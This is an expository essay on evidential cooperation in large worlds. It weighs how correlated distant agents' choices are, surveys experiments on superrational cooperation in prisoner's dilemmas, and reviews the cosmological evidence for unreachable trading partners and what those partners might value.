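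Common origins are harder to dismiss because they shift that balance, but they do not settle it. People raised in the same culture with similar educations still disagree about what matters. The clearest human example in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Finnveden 2023) is the division between people who mainly want to fill the future with good things and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Both groups include people who have thought about ECL in similar ways.

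Finnveden thinks the argument for helping the other side is much the same whichever side one is on, which suggests that one's decision is equally good evidence about both. But he notes that most of what anyone knows about how people respond to ECL comes from watching other people decide. One's own decision may therefore add information mainly about especially similar agents, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity. Given this uncertainty, he estimates that his decisions are at least 10% as good evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so he should give their values at least 10% as much weight as his own. For aliens picked at random, he would be surprised if the right weight were above one half.

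### How much a weak correlation leaves to trade

On these estimates, A has a reason to give, but often only a very small amount. Let r be p − q, which is how much more likely B is to give if A gives, and suppose that each is considering a gift of x units. A's expected gain from giving is then √(100 − x) − 10 + r√x, which is largest when x is 100r²/(1 + r²).

The same formula applies to a large population with equal numbers of forest-lovers and music-lovers. There, r is the strength of A's evidence about a music-lover divided by the strength of its evidence about another forest-lover, and the gain is relative to what a forest-lover would lose or receive.

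| r | Best gift, out of 100 units | Gain at the best gift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.14 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

At Finnveden's lower figure of 10%, A should give away a single unit, and the gain is about a hundredth of what it would be with equal evidence about both groups. A larger population would not justify a larger gift. If the population grows a thousandfold and the proportions stay the same, the benefits from music-lovers and the losses from other forest-lovers both grow a thousandfold.

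A group's larger numbers can make up for a weaker correlation with each member. If music-lovers outnumber forest-lovers by ten to one, but A's choice is a tenth as good evidence about each music-lover as about each forest-lover, the two effects cancel and an even split is best again. Finnveden uses the same kind of calculation for people who think that far more agents share their dislike of suffering than share their detailed picture of a good future. If ten times as many agents share the dislike of suffering, but are half as correlated with the person deciding, work against suffering becomes five times as valuable to that person.

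For the critics to be right, correlated agents' tendency to share values must be strong enough to outweigh the number of agents who want something else, and nobody has measured either quantity. Oesterheld himself asked whether cooperators might form clusters according to how strongly they are correlated, and said the question would matter most if agents with the same values are especially strongly correlated. The critics have made a good case that they are. Oesterheld is right that any set of values is compatible with a given decision theory, but A needs to know which minds are common, not just which are possible.

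The case for a correlation with AI systems that have different aims from ours is weaker still, at least for a human deciding today. In *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?*, Finnveden regards this correlation as less likely than one with other people. He also expects it to be less likely than one with evolved aliens, because AI systems' minds and the decisions they will face probably differ more from ours.

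### Whether the estimates have a right answer

The gap between 10% and one half raises the question of what would make either figure correct. Oesterheld notes that a correlation between two decisions makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. If two copies always cooperate, a record of their choices would show no correlation, because neither choice varies, but the correlation exists for someone who does not yet know what the copies will do.

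A's estimate of how strongly its choice is correlated with B's rests on two conditional beliefs, one about what B does if A splits and one about what B does if A keeps everything. A will only do one of these things, so even if it later learned what B chose, it could test only one of the beliefs. A reasoner who is bad at predicting mathematics or physics keeps running into failures that force it to improve, but nothing similar corrects a reasoner who misjudges what would have followed from an act it never performed. Two very capable reasoners might therefore agree on every fact they can check and still disagree about how strongly their choices are linked.

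Such a disagreement can block a trade that both sides want. For example, A might consider committing to split with anyone who makes the same commitment, but decide against it because its rules of thumb about minds like B's suggest that B would respond badly. B would have responded well, but B works out that A has made no commitment, so B keeps everything. Neither sees a prediction fail, so neither has any reason to change its methods, and the same thing can happen with the next partner.

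Agents who can observe each other can escape this problem by occasionally cooperating at random and seeing what happens, but agents in separate universes never see the result. Armstrong's self-confirming linkings do not solve the problem either, because a shared belief that A and B are not linked is equally self-confirming.

Oesterheld accepts that the right correlation probably depends on an agent's prior beliefs, but he still thinks it makes sense to speak of a correct answer. That answer would follow from a full account of rational choice and of how an agent that is part of the world should form beliefs about it, but no such account exists. A more modest reply is that able reasoners tend to discover the same efficient tools for predicting complicated things, and will use them to reach similar conclusions about links between minds. This reply is convincing for near-copies, but least convincing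 for the distant partners ECL relies on, who have different histories and aims.

A has to act on some estimate of r and may as well use its best one, so the lack of an agreed answer is not a reason for A to keep everything. But B must also reach a high enough estimate by its own methods. The possibility that B judges these things differently is therefore a further reason for A to lower its estimate of r.

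### Evidence that would help, and evidence that would hurt

The postal worker's news showed that an evidential reasoner has to be careful about what it tries to find out, and Finnveden gives the same warning. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, says that learning a lot about a partner seems good in classic acausal trade but bad in ECL, and suggests that the two cases may involve different kinds of knowledge.

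A numerical example supports that suggestion. If A thinks it equally likely that B's choice always matches its own and that the two choices are unrelated, then r is 0.5, A gives 20 units, and its expected gain is 1.18. If A could first learn which of the two is true, it would give 50 units or nothing, and its expected gain would rise to 2.07. But if A learned what B has chosen, it would keep everything and the trade would be lost. A should therefore want to learn how strong the link is without learning what B has chosen. This may be hard, because the obvious way to study the link is to study how B decides.

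Evidence about reasoners in general avoids this danger. The most useful finding would be how well people's choices in a one-shot dilemma predict the choices of others who have heard the same arguments, both when those others share their values and when they do not. If the predictions were almost as good for people with different values, the argument from common origins would be much weaker. If they were close to useless for those people, Finnveden's 10% would start to look too high. Researchers could run the same comparison on AI systems, some with the same design but different goals and others with the same goals but different designs. Experiments on people alone would not answer the hardest part of the question, because all humans share an evolutionary history and A's partners may share none of it.

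## Whether people cooperate with others who think alike

Experiments can show whether people treat their own choice as evidence about what others will choose, but not whether they are right to do so. As Oesterheld notes, a causal decision theorist can always reply that the other player would have cooperated anyway. The experiments matter to A because they indicate how common this way of thinking is among humans, the only species whose reasoning anyone can test.

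### Hofstadter's letters and his lottery

Hofstadter expected most of his twenty friends to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. None of the cooperators whose reasons he reports used his argument. One tossed a coin, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, and another did not want to be named in print as a defector. Several defectors relied on dominance. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost a night's sleep over it, but he defected because he decided he might as well treat everyone else's choice as fixed.

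Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning and still defected. He assumed that the others were going through the same thoughts as he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and inferred that six or seven people would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting in such a group. Psychologists call his first step, using oneself as a guide to other people, *social projection*. A superrational player would also have assumed that the others would reach the same final decision.

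Twenty of Hofstadter's friends are a poor sample, and his letter may not have set up the right problem. He told the players that they were all very bright, but later wished he had also told them to decide by reason alone, and that everyone else had the same instruction. Some players may have accepted the symmetry but distrusted the other nineteen.

A variant by the mathematician Bob Wolf isolates that distrust. Each of twenty people can push a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Pushing is not dominant, since holding back is better if everyone else holds back. Wolf said he would push even if the other players were all logicians. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others hold back. If they decide independently, that requires each of them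 to be about 89% likely to hold back.

Hofstadter's column also announced a "Luring Lottery". Anyone could send a postcard asking for any number of entries, and the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Their best common policy was to roll an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and send a single entry only if one particular side came up, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million and 14 asked for a googolplex. Dozens of readers competed to define inconceivably large numbers, so the prize was effectively zero.

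The lottery is a seriously flawed measure of superrationality because nearly everyone who followed the best policy would have sent nothing. A few readers wrote that they had rolled and lost, but nobody can count those who didn't write. One greedy reader was also enough to destroy the prize.

### Cooperation when the other player's move is unknown

A better test is to tell some players what the other player has done. An evidential reasoner stops cooperating once she knows the other's move, as the postal worker example showed, but someone who cooperates out of kindness has no such reason to stop.

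In *Thinking through uncertainty*, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) compared how people play a prisoner's dilemma when they know the other player's move and when they don't. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* describes how participants played a series of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. In some games, participants learned that they had won a place in a "bonus group" and could use information about the opponent's move. According to the results Oesterheld quotes, participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know.

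Later results point the same way but less strongly. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven experiments of this kind, and in four, defection was least common when the other's move was unknown. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 72 college students against anonymous opponents who did not exist. Each student played 150 rounds, 50 in each condition. The table gives the share of choices that were defections.

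| Experiment | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 experiment | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| Average of the seven experiments | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| 2026 experiment | 80% | 70% | 64% |

Altruism cannot account for the 1992 figures. Suppose participants had fixed preferences, however generous, about both players' payoffs. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who would defect against both a known cooperator and a known defector should also defect when the other player's move is unknown. Participants cooperated in 3% of games after learning of a defection and in 16% after learning of cooperation, so such preferences could explain a cooperation rate of at most 19% when the move was unknown, but the actual rate was 37%. The 2026 figures are less decisive, because the same sum gives a maximum of 50%, well above the 36% that cooperated. However,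 fixed preferences could explain that 36% only if some people preferred cooperating with defectors to cooperating with cooperators.

Oesterheld counts the 1992 pattern as some evidence of acausal reasoning, but notes that the standard explanation is irrationality. Xin and colleagues describe one version of that explanation, a "reluctance to think". A player who knows the other's move has only one comparison to make, while one who doesn't must work through two cases and may not notice that defecting is better in both.

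Xin and colleagues also fitted a model to participants' choices and response times to separate instinct from deliberation. The initial leaning towards cooperation was about the same whether the other's move was unknown or known to be cooperative, but deliberation pushed participants towards defection less strongly when the move was unknown. This is evidence against a simple impulse of kindness as the explanation, but evidential reasoning and a reluctance to think would both produce this result.

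Shafir and Tversky discussed *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as if they could influence something that they know they cannot influence. George Quattrone and Tversky had reported a similar tendency in 1984. Participants in a medical test chose the actions that went with a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although those actions could not affect their health. *Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) recounts Quattrone and Tversky's comparison with Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save, so hard work could produce signs of having been chosen but could not change the choice. Acting to produce such signs is the mistake that critics of EDT see in the smoking lesion problem, so it would be a poor basis for a trade.

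Varying the order of moves can help distinguish an illusion of influence from evidential reasoning. *An illusion of control modulates the reluctance to tempt fate* (2011) describes a 1998 experiment by Morris, Sim and Girotto. Some participants faced an opponent who had already made a hidden choice, and others faced one who had not yet chosen but would not see the participant's move. People cooperated more in the second case. An evidential reasoner has no reason to care about the order, so the extra cooperation looks like the result of an illusion of influence. Any cooperation with opponents who had already chosen could still come from evidential reasoning.

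Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the same general effect when participants stated their own beliefs about the other player's move. The effect also appeared in an asymmetric dilemma and in a game that was not a dilemma. Hofstadter's argument has little bearing on such games, so part of the effect probably comes from a more general difficulty in thinking about uncertain cases.

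### How much people infer from their own choices

In a 1977 experiment that Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "REPENT". Students who agreed thought that 63.5% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused thought that only 23.3% would. The gap of about 40 percentage points, or 0.40, is just under the 0.414 that A needs for an even split.

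However, A needs to know how much one person's estimate should change with that person's own choice, and the gap is between two groups of people. The students may have first formed a view of their peers and then done what they thought was normal.

A simple calculation suggests how much one's own choice should count as evidence of what others will choose. Suppose a player in Hofstadter's game considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely. If she treats her own choice as a single observation, she should expect two thirds of the others to cooperate if she does, and one third if she defects. She can expect $2.00 from each pairing by cooperating and $2.33 by defecting, so she should still defect. The one-third difference in expected cooperation is also too small to justify A's even split, though it is enough to justify the gift of 10 units. If she had already seen seven other people's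 choices, her own would change her estimate by only a tenth.

Players who know that they reason alike can infer more. Oesterheld reports a study by Fischer (2009) in which people's cooperation in a one-shot dilemma was correlated with how likely they thought their opponent was to make the same choice as they did. An evidential reasoner would behave in this way. If s is the chance that the other player matches her, whichever move she makes, she should cooperate when

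s/(1 − s) > (T − S)/(R − P).

In Hofstadter's game, the right-hand side is 2.5, so s must exceed about 71%. A larger gain from mutual cooperation lowers the threshold, and Gächter and co-authors found that people cooperate more as that gain increases. But players who care about the other person's winnings would also do so. Fischer's participants may also have reported a high chance of a match to justify cooperating.

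Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite work by Acevedo and Krueger (2005) indicating that people reason evidentially about other humans but not about non-human opponents. They also report that this reasoning seems automatic, since distraction does not hamper it, people are unaware of using it, and suspending it takes effort. Superrational cooperation, by contrast, is a conclusion reached by deliberate reasoning. If a human cooperates only out of an automatic habit of projecting their own choices onto others, their cooperation is evidence about what minds with the same habit will do. A mind elsewhere that has worked through the argument for acausal trade may not have that habit.

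### Telling the explanations apart

Many people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas for reasons unrelated to similarity. Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite cooperation rates of about 50% when the moves have neutral labels, and up to 60% when experimenters give the game a friendlier name. A new name changes neither the payoffs nor the symmetry, so it should not affect a superrational player. Oesterheld mentions an experiment in which people played differently when shown a video image of another participant, a subtle cue that their reputation was at stake.

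Dhami and al-Nowaihi argue that dislike of inequality is too weak to explain so much cooperation. In their game, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. They calculate that a player will cooperate with a cooperator only if the weight she puts on not being ahead is above 0.67. In one set of estimates, 90% of people have a weight of 0.60 or less. But their version of the model halves the effect of this weight. In the standard two-player version, the threshold is 0.33, and in another set of estimates they cite, 40% of people have a weight of 0.60. Dislike of inequality could therefore explain a good deal of ordinary cooperation, though not the 1992 pattern.

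Players may also cooperate out of habit. Most dealings between people are repeated, and a player may bring habits from them to a one-round game. In public-goods experiments, where each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, contributions start high and then fall. This could be because players are unlearning a habit, because they were confused at first, or because they are disappointed in the others.

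Daley and Sadowski (2016), in *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"*, show that their model of magical thinking in prisoner's dilemmas is logically distinct from models of altruism, inequality aversion and reciprocity, so experiments can in principle separate these explanations. The table gives the likely behaviour, under each explanation, of someone who cooperates without knowing the other player's move.

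| Reason for cooperating | Learns that the other cooperated | Other has already chosen in secret | Opponent is a simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superrational reasoning | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Altruism | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Illusion of influence | defects | defects | uncertain |
| Confusion about the two cases | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Habit of returning favours | cooperates | cooperates | uncertain |

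No single column distinguishes superrational reasoning from all the rival explanations, so an experiment would have to test the same people in all three situations. It could also vary how similar opponents are, truthfully telling players how often their opponent made the same choice as them in earlier dilemmas. Superrational players should cooperate more with opponents who usually chose as they did, but only when they don't know the opponent's current move. If players simply like people who resemble them, they should still cooperate more with similar opponents after learning the move.

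### Superrationality between people on Earth

Oesterheld is inclined to think that people have no strong acausal intuitions in everyday life. Drescher thinks that people implicitly take acausal considerations into account, but are easily argued out of them because they lack an explicit theory. The philosopher John Leslie saw a trace of evidential reasoning in voters who ask what would happen if everyone in their party stayed in bed.

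Even if people did reason this way, Oesterheld would expect it to matter little on Earth, partly because people have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. There are also too few people for many weak correlations to add up, so the ordinary effects of an act may well outweigh what it indicates about others. Finally, people rarely face a one-shot dilemma against someone they know to be very like them. They usually meet again, so sensible people can already cooperate by causal means, using strategies such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

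He also argues from evolution. Reproduction and upbringing make people rather like near-copies of one another, and our ancestors often faced situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Natural selection could therefore have favoured superrational reasoning if it brought large benefits, yet most people do not seem to reason that way. But Oesterheld points out that evolution could also have made creatures cooperate instinctively with anyone very similar to them. If it did, we can infer only that superrational reasoning would have added little to those instincts, and the correlations between relatives may still have been important.

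The small number of people and the availability of causal cooperation don't count against trading with agents in other universes. But Oesterheld infers from the experiments that people who take acausal reasoning seriously are not strongly correlated with the average person. If minds elsewhere are like ours in this respect, A should expect only a minority of them to be possible partners. It should not count on everyone who would cooperate in a laboratory, because many would do so out of kindness, habit or confusion, and A's choice is little evidence about any of these.

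## Whether unreachable trading partners exist

If B does not exist, A gains no forests elsewhere, however well A reasons. Direct observation can't show whether B exists, because a partner A could observe would not be wholly out of contact. The case for such partners therefore rests on theories that physicists have tested in the observable universe, and on untested philosophical arguments.

### A very large or infinite space

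The least exotic possibility is that ordinary space continues far beyond what we can see. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction, because light from further away has not had time to reach us. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called infinite space the simplest and most popular model.

Cosmologists test this idea by measuring how space curves. If matter fills space evenly on the largest scales, space is closed (curved like the surface of a ball), flat, or open (curved the opposite way). A closed universe has a finite volume, while flat and open universes are infinite if they have the simplest topology. The curvature parameter Ω_K is negative for a closed universe, zero for a flat one and positive for an open one.

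The main evidence for a closed universe came from the Planck satellite's 2018 measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Taken alone, these favoured a closed universe by more than three standard errors. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) describes Planck as the historical outlier, since results from galaxy surveys and newer ground-based telescopes are compatible with a flat universe. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines microwave background data with distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument and finds Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011. This favours an open universe by about two standard errors, which is too weak to rule out a flat one.

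Even a measurement showing that space is perfectly flat would not prove that it is infinite. *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?* points out that a flat universe can be finite if it has an unusual topology, like a video game screen on which a player who leaves on the right reappears on the left. A slightly closed universe would also look flat to any instrument.

But a closed universe would have to be large. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), in *Applications of Bayesian model averaging*, put its radius of curvature above 42 gigaparsecs, or 137 billion light years, with 99% probability. By a rough estimate from the newer data, even if Ω_K were −0.001, nearly three standard errors below the DESI value, space would have room for about 4,000 regions the size of the observable universe.

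There is no comparable upper limit. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) explains that the apparent limit for closed universes in *How flat can you get?* (2009) is an artifact of that paper's analysis, which groups larger closed universes with infinite ones. It also cites the physicist Don Page, who extrapolated from one model of the early universe to a size of at least 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10¹²² Hubble volumes, without fully endorsing the figure.

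The size of the universe affects which partners it contains. If starting conditions varied at random, an infinite space would contain near-copies of A as well as strangers, because matter in a region of a given size can form only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. A universe with four thousand times the volume of the observable one would contain no near-copies, and it would contain strangers only if intelligent life is common enough.

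These agents are too far apart to interact because the expansion of space is speeding up. If dark energy, the presumed cause, has a constant density, a signal sent today will never reach anything beyond a certain distance. The DESI data fit a dark energy that changes over time better than a constant one, by 2.7 standard errors when combined with data on the background radiation and 3.2 when supernova data are added. If the acceleration eventually stopped, signals could cross distances that now seem impossible to cross. But in an infinite universe, there would always be agents whose signals had not yet arrived.

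### Bubble universes and Everett branches

Inflation is the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast, which would explain why distant regions look so alike and space looks so flat. In many versions, inflation continues forever in some regions and ends in others, each of which becomes a bubble universe. The space between most bubbles keeps expanding too fast for anything to cross. Bubbles may differ in their particles, physical constants and even number of dimensions.

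*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 1,675 people through the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*. Of these, 50.8% preferred inflation as an explanation, and 7.7% preferred a bouncing or cyclic universe, which could hold an endless succession of civilisations even if space is small. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) also found that inflation was the most popular answer among 85 participants at a specialist conference, though it did not win a majority.

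Support for bubble universes is probably lower, since they require both that inflation happened and that it is eternal. In the larger survey, 19.9% chose the closest answer, that a multiverse explains why the physical constants permit life. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), an analysis of data from the South Pole Telescope, notes that inflation should leave curvature far too small to detect. A confirmed curvature of Ω_K = 0.002 would therefore favour an infinite space but pose a problem for the simplest versions of inflation.

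The Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics allows for another kind of partner. It holds that every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Each result leaves traces in so many particles that the branches soon have no detectable effect on each other.

In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 11.0% of respondents thought the many-worlds interpretation was the most likely, while 35.7% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, in which measurement collapses the quantum state to a single result. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 responses, described in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, the figures were 15% for many worlds and 36% for Copenhagen. Both results for many worlds are near the bottom of the 10% to 50% range that Oesterheld cited in 2017.

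These percentages are a poor guide to the likelihood that other branches exist. Only 24% of *Nature*'s respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while others considered it merely adequate or useful. Copenhagen's share fell to 20% among those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations. People who believe in one kind of multiverse also tend to believe in another. In the larger survey, 87 people chose both many worlds and the multiverse explanation of the constants, compared with about 36 expected if the answers were unrelated. The two results may partly reflect a single attitude to unobservable worlds.

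### Simulations and the mathematical multiverse

Partners might also live in computer simulations, or run the one that A lives in. No observation supports this. The usual argument for it is that advanced civilisations could simulate so many minds that most minds like ours would be simulated. The isolation between a simulation's inhabitants and whoever runs it is one-sided, because whoever runs it can watch and interfere but the inhabitants cannot reach out.

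Oesterheld discusses Paul Almond's proposal that the existence of such worlds depends acausally on our choices. If our civilisation decides to build simulated worlds, that is evidence that similar civilisations do the same, which makes it more likely that we are in a simulation. A civilisation might therefore build simulations whose inhabitants are treated well and have an afterlife, to raise the chance that it already lives in one. Oesterheld objects that the effect may be negligible, because if a single civilisation could run vastly more simulated civilisations than there are real ones, we are probably simulated whatever we decide.

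Tegmark's mathematical multiverse is the broadest proposal, since it holds that every mathematical structure exists physically. The philosopher David Lewis's modal realism similarly holds that every possible world is as real as ours. Such worlds cannot interact because they share no space or time. Oesterheld notes that physicists rarely discuss these views, though some people find them simple and elegant. On these views, every conceivable trading partner exists, but everything also happens in some world whatever A does, so no act seems better than any other.

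### Near-copies, strangers and the weight of a branch

| Setting | Support | Likely partners |
|---|---|---|
| Very large or infinite space | Fits current measurements, which cannot prove it | Strangers, and near-copies if space is infinite |
| Bubble universes | Follow from many versions of inflation | Very varied, some under other physical laws |
| Everett branches | A minority view among physicists | Near-copies in recent branches, strangers in old ones |
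| Simulations | Philosophical argument only | Whatever the builders choose |
| Mathematical multiverse | Philosophical argument only | Every possible agent |

A branch that separated from A's last week contains someone who reasons almost exactly as A does and who also wants forests. Their choices are almost perfectly correlated, but they have nothing to trade because they want the same thing. Strangers in distant regions have more varied goals, but A knows less about what they want and has weaker evidence about how they choose.

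The best partners may be agents who think much like A but have a different goal. One example is a version of A who grew up to love music, in a branch produced by a chance quantum event in A's youth. If the Everett interpretation is right, such partners almost certainly exist, which partly answers the objection that agents who reason alike usually want the same things. But most of the people who closely resemble A may still love forests, in which case A's choice is better evidence about their choices than about those of the music-lovers.

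How much such a partner matters also depends on the weight of its branch. Quantum mechanics assigns these weights, and they match the probabilities that physicists observe, so a result with a 90% probability has nine times the weight of one with a 10% probability. Defenders of the Everett interpretation usually say that an agent should care about branches in proportion to their weight. Counting branches instead would not work, because the splitting is gradual and yields no definite number.

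If B's branch has w times the weight of A's, an even split benefits A only if p − q exceeds 0.414/w. When w is below 0.414, an even split leaves A worse off even if the correlation is perfect. If B's branch has a tenth of the weight of A's, A can give away at most 19 of its 100 units without ending up worse off, even if B devotes everything to forests.

Other settings need a measure too. For the mathematical multiverse, one proposal gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program could generate, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. This would make it matter again which act an agent chooses, but nobody has shown that simple worlds deserve more concern.

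### What one more act adds to an infinite world

If there are already infinitely many forests, planting another leaves the total infinite. The same is true if every agent like A plants one. Oesterheld uses Nick Bostrom's term "class action" for the second case, in which each copy has only a finite effect but the choice acausally affects an infinite amount of value.

One repair is to ignore the totals and add up the differences that a choice makes. This works for a causal reasoner, whose choice changes only a finite amount, but an evidential reasoner may have infinitely many differences to add. Suppose A's splitting goes with infinitely many extra music-lovers splitting, each a gain of 7.07 for A, and infinitely many extra forest-lovers splitting, each a loss of 2.93. If we group each gain with two losses, every group sums to +1.21, but if we group each gain with three losses, every group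 sums to −1.72. Both groupings include every gain and loss, so the overall sum has no definite sign.

In a finite population, A could settle this by checking whether forest-lovers outnumber music-lovers by more than 2.4 to one. In an infinite population, that ratio depends on the order in which A counts them. MacAskill and colleagues count outwards from the agent, which gives a stable ratio if space is roughly uniform but has the ethical drawback described earlier. This method doesn't work for Everett branches, which have no distance between them, and cosmologists have no agreed way to count bubble universes.

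Discounting distant places can make the total finite, but it is hard to see why a forest or a person should matter less for being far away. Discounting also reduces trade. If A and B each value the other's universe a tenth as much as their own, each should give away only about one unit, even if they are certain to choose alike.

Another option is to value the average amount of forest per unit of volume. A single act then has no value, because its finite effect doesn't change the average over an infinite volume. Only a choice correlated with those of a fixed share of all agents can change it. This suits acausal traders, but it implies that saving one life has no value unless similar agents elsewhere also save lives. Using hyperreal numbers, in which an infinite total plus one is larger than the total, avoids that result, but the resulting rankings can depend on a technical choice that neither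 ethics nor physics settles.

Oesterheld expects the eventual solution to preserve most conclusions of finite ethics. That is plausible for acts that help some and harm nobody, but less so for trade, where the answer depends on how the gains compare with the losses.

### If the universe is small

A small universe avoids these infinities but weakens the case for ECL, which relies on many weak correlations. If A's splitting raises each agent's chance of splitting by one percentage point, A needs about 71 pairs of forest-lovers and music-lovers to recover its 2.93. The closed universe of 4,000 observable universes would contain enough if there were one such pair for every 60 or so observable universes. Nobody knows whether intelligent life is that common, and we have found none beyond Earth.

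Oesterheld argues that agents who are unsure how large the universe is should give more weight to the possibility that it is large, because their choices matter more if it is. The reasoning parallels the Evidentialist's Wager, but the doubt is about whether partners exist rather than about EDT. Oesterheld notes that the argument reverses for someone who wants to raise average welfare, since one person can affect the average much more in a small universe.

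Even if A has no actual partners, it might trade with merely possible ones if it is updateless. A would advance the goals of an agent who could have existed, provided that agent would have advanced A's goals had it existed instead. This is harder to accept than the earlier coin toss, in which B was poor but real, because here A gives up actual forests for someone who never exists. Simulated partners don't require a large universe either, since someone could build them in this one. Some proposals for bargaining with AI systems rely on that possibility.

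## Estimating what unreachable partners want

Even if B exists and reasons as A does, A still has to know that B wants music, and A can never ask. If A guesses wrongly and spends 50 units on paintings, A gives up 2.93 and B gains nothing. If B also guesses wrongly, A gets no forests.

### Which partners A could help

Besides gains worth having, Oesterheld lists four conditions that a partner's values must meet.

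The partner must care about the state of the world, and not just about its own acts or state of mind. A person whose only aim is to keep her own promises gains nothing from anything A does. Many people who reject consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, may still meet this condition. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, only 23.6% favoured consequentialism and 44.1% favoured an ethics of duty or virtue, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and only 7.6% would not. Oesterheld adds that people who follow moral rules usually want others to follow them too, so a partner who refuses to kill may also value a universe with fewer murders.

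The partner must also care about A's universe. Human concern seems to fade with distance. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give little to charity, and most of what they give goes to local causes. However, the partner doesn't need to know that A's universe exists, because in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), A's reward can come from an agent other than the partner.

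Third, A must be able to do something useful to its partners. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a species of gifted decision theorists who can live only under other physical laws. They care only about Namuhs, and not about simulated ones, so A cannot help them. He also imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value a proof only the first time anyone finds it. A doesn't know what they have already proved, and they could probably prove anything that A could.

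Finally, A must be able to learn the partner's values in enough detail. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a small error in describing them can ruin the result. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld thinks this is overstated, because a repetitive but happy world is still far better than one full of suffering, though he admits his own values may influence that judgment.

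He also points out that A has an easier task than someone who wants to give an AI system the values of one particular species, because A only has to serve values that some partner holds. If A gets one partner's values slightly wrong, the result will still please a partner with slightly different values when the values of evolved minds lie close together, but it may please nobody when they form small clusters with empty space between them.

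### What distant minds probably value

Oesterheld suggests starting with human values and asking which of them evolution would tend to produce elsewhere and which are accidents of our history.

Natural selection produces preferences one at a time, as tools for survival and reproduction, so A should expect most evolved minds to want a messy mixture of things. Some preferences depend on a species' way of life. A desire for revenge, for example, is useful only to social animals that can remember who wronged them. Helping those who can return the favour is useful in many environments, so Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of at least some others.

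Cultural evolution gives A a reason to discount values specific to one tradition, because religions and nations combine values partly by chance. Oesterheld notes that in a large enough multiverse, some version of the Bible contains a command to fast during Ramadan. A can therefore expect many partners to care about preserving traditions, but few to care about any particular tradition that A knows.

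Culture also affects who takes ECL seriously. Oesterheld expects the idea to attract open-minded, philosophically inclined people, and people whose values are unusual in their own society, since cooperation matters more to them. In surveys of the LessWrong community, people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem outnumbered those who would take both by about ten to one. Respondents were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But LessWrong is a single community whose members read many of the same things, and early adopters are often unrepresentative, just as the typical computer user of 1970 was very different from the typical user today.

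A also needs to know what its partners want for distant places, which may differ from what they want at home. For example, someone might support legal cannabis but be uneasy if their daughter smoked it. According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about distant things more abstractly and focus on their central features. If so, A could satisfy its partners' values for distant places without getting every detail right.

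In a 2013 study that Oesterheld describes, Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine how changes such as legalising marijuana would affect society by 2050. The only consistent predictor of support for a change was whether people thought it would make others more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty or economic development mattered less, or only in some cases. The finding suggests that A should try to fill its universe with kind people.

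However, the evidence for that is thin. The researchers did not ask about overall welfare, so participants may have valued kindness as a sign of welfare. Many participants could also expect to be alive in 2050, so that year is much less remote to them than another universe. Oesterheld warned that findings in social psychology often fail to replicate.

A must also decide whether to serve what its partners want now or what they would want after reflection. Oesterheld gives the example of a thirsty woman who asks for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned. She would clearly change her mind if she knew. Predicting what people would want after hearing every moral argument is harder, because even professional philosophers' judgments depend on the order in which they consider cases. He recommends idealising each partner's values in the way that partner would approve of, but concedes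 that this is very hard to find out.

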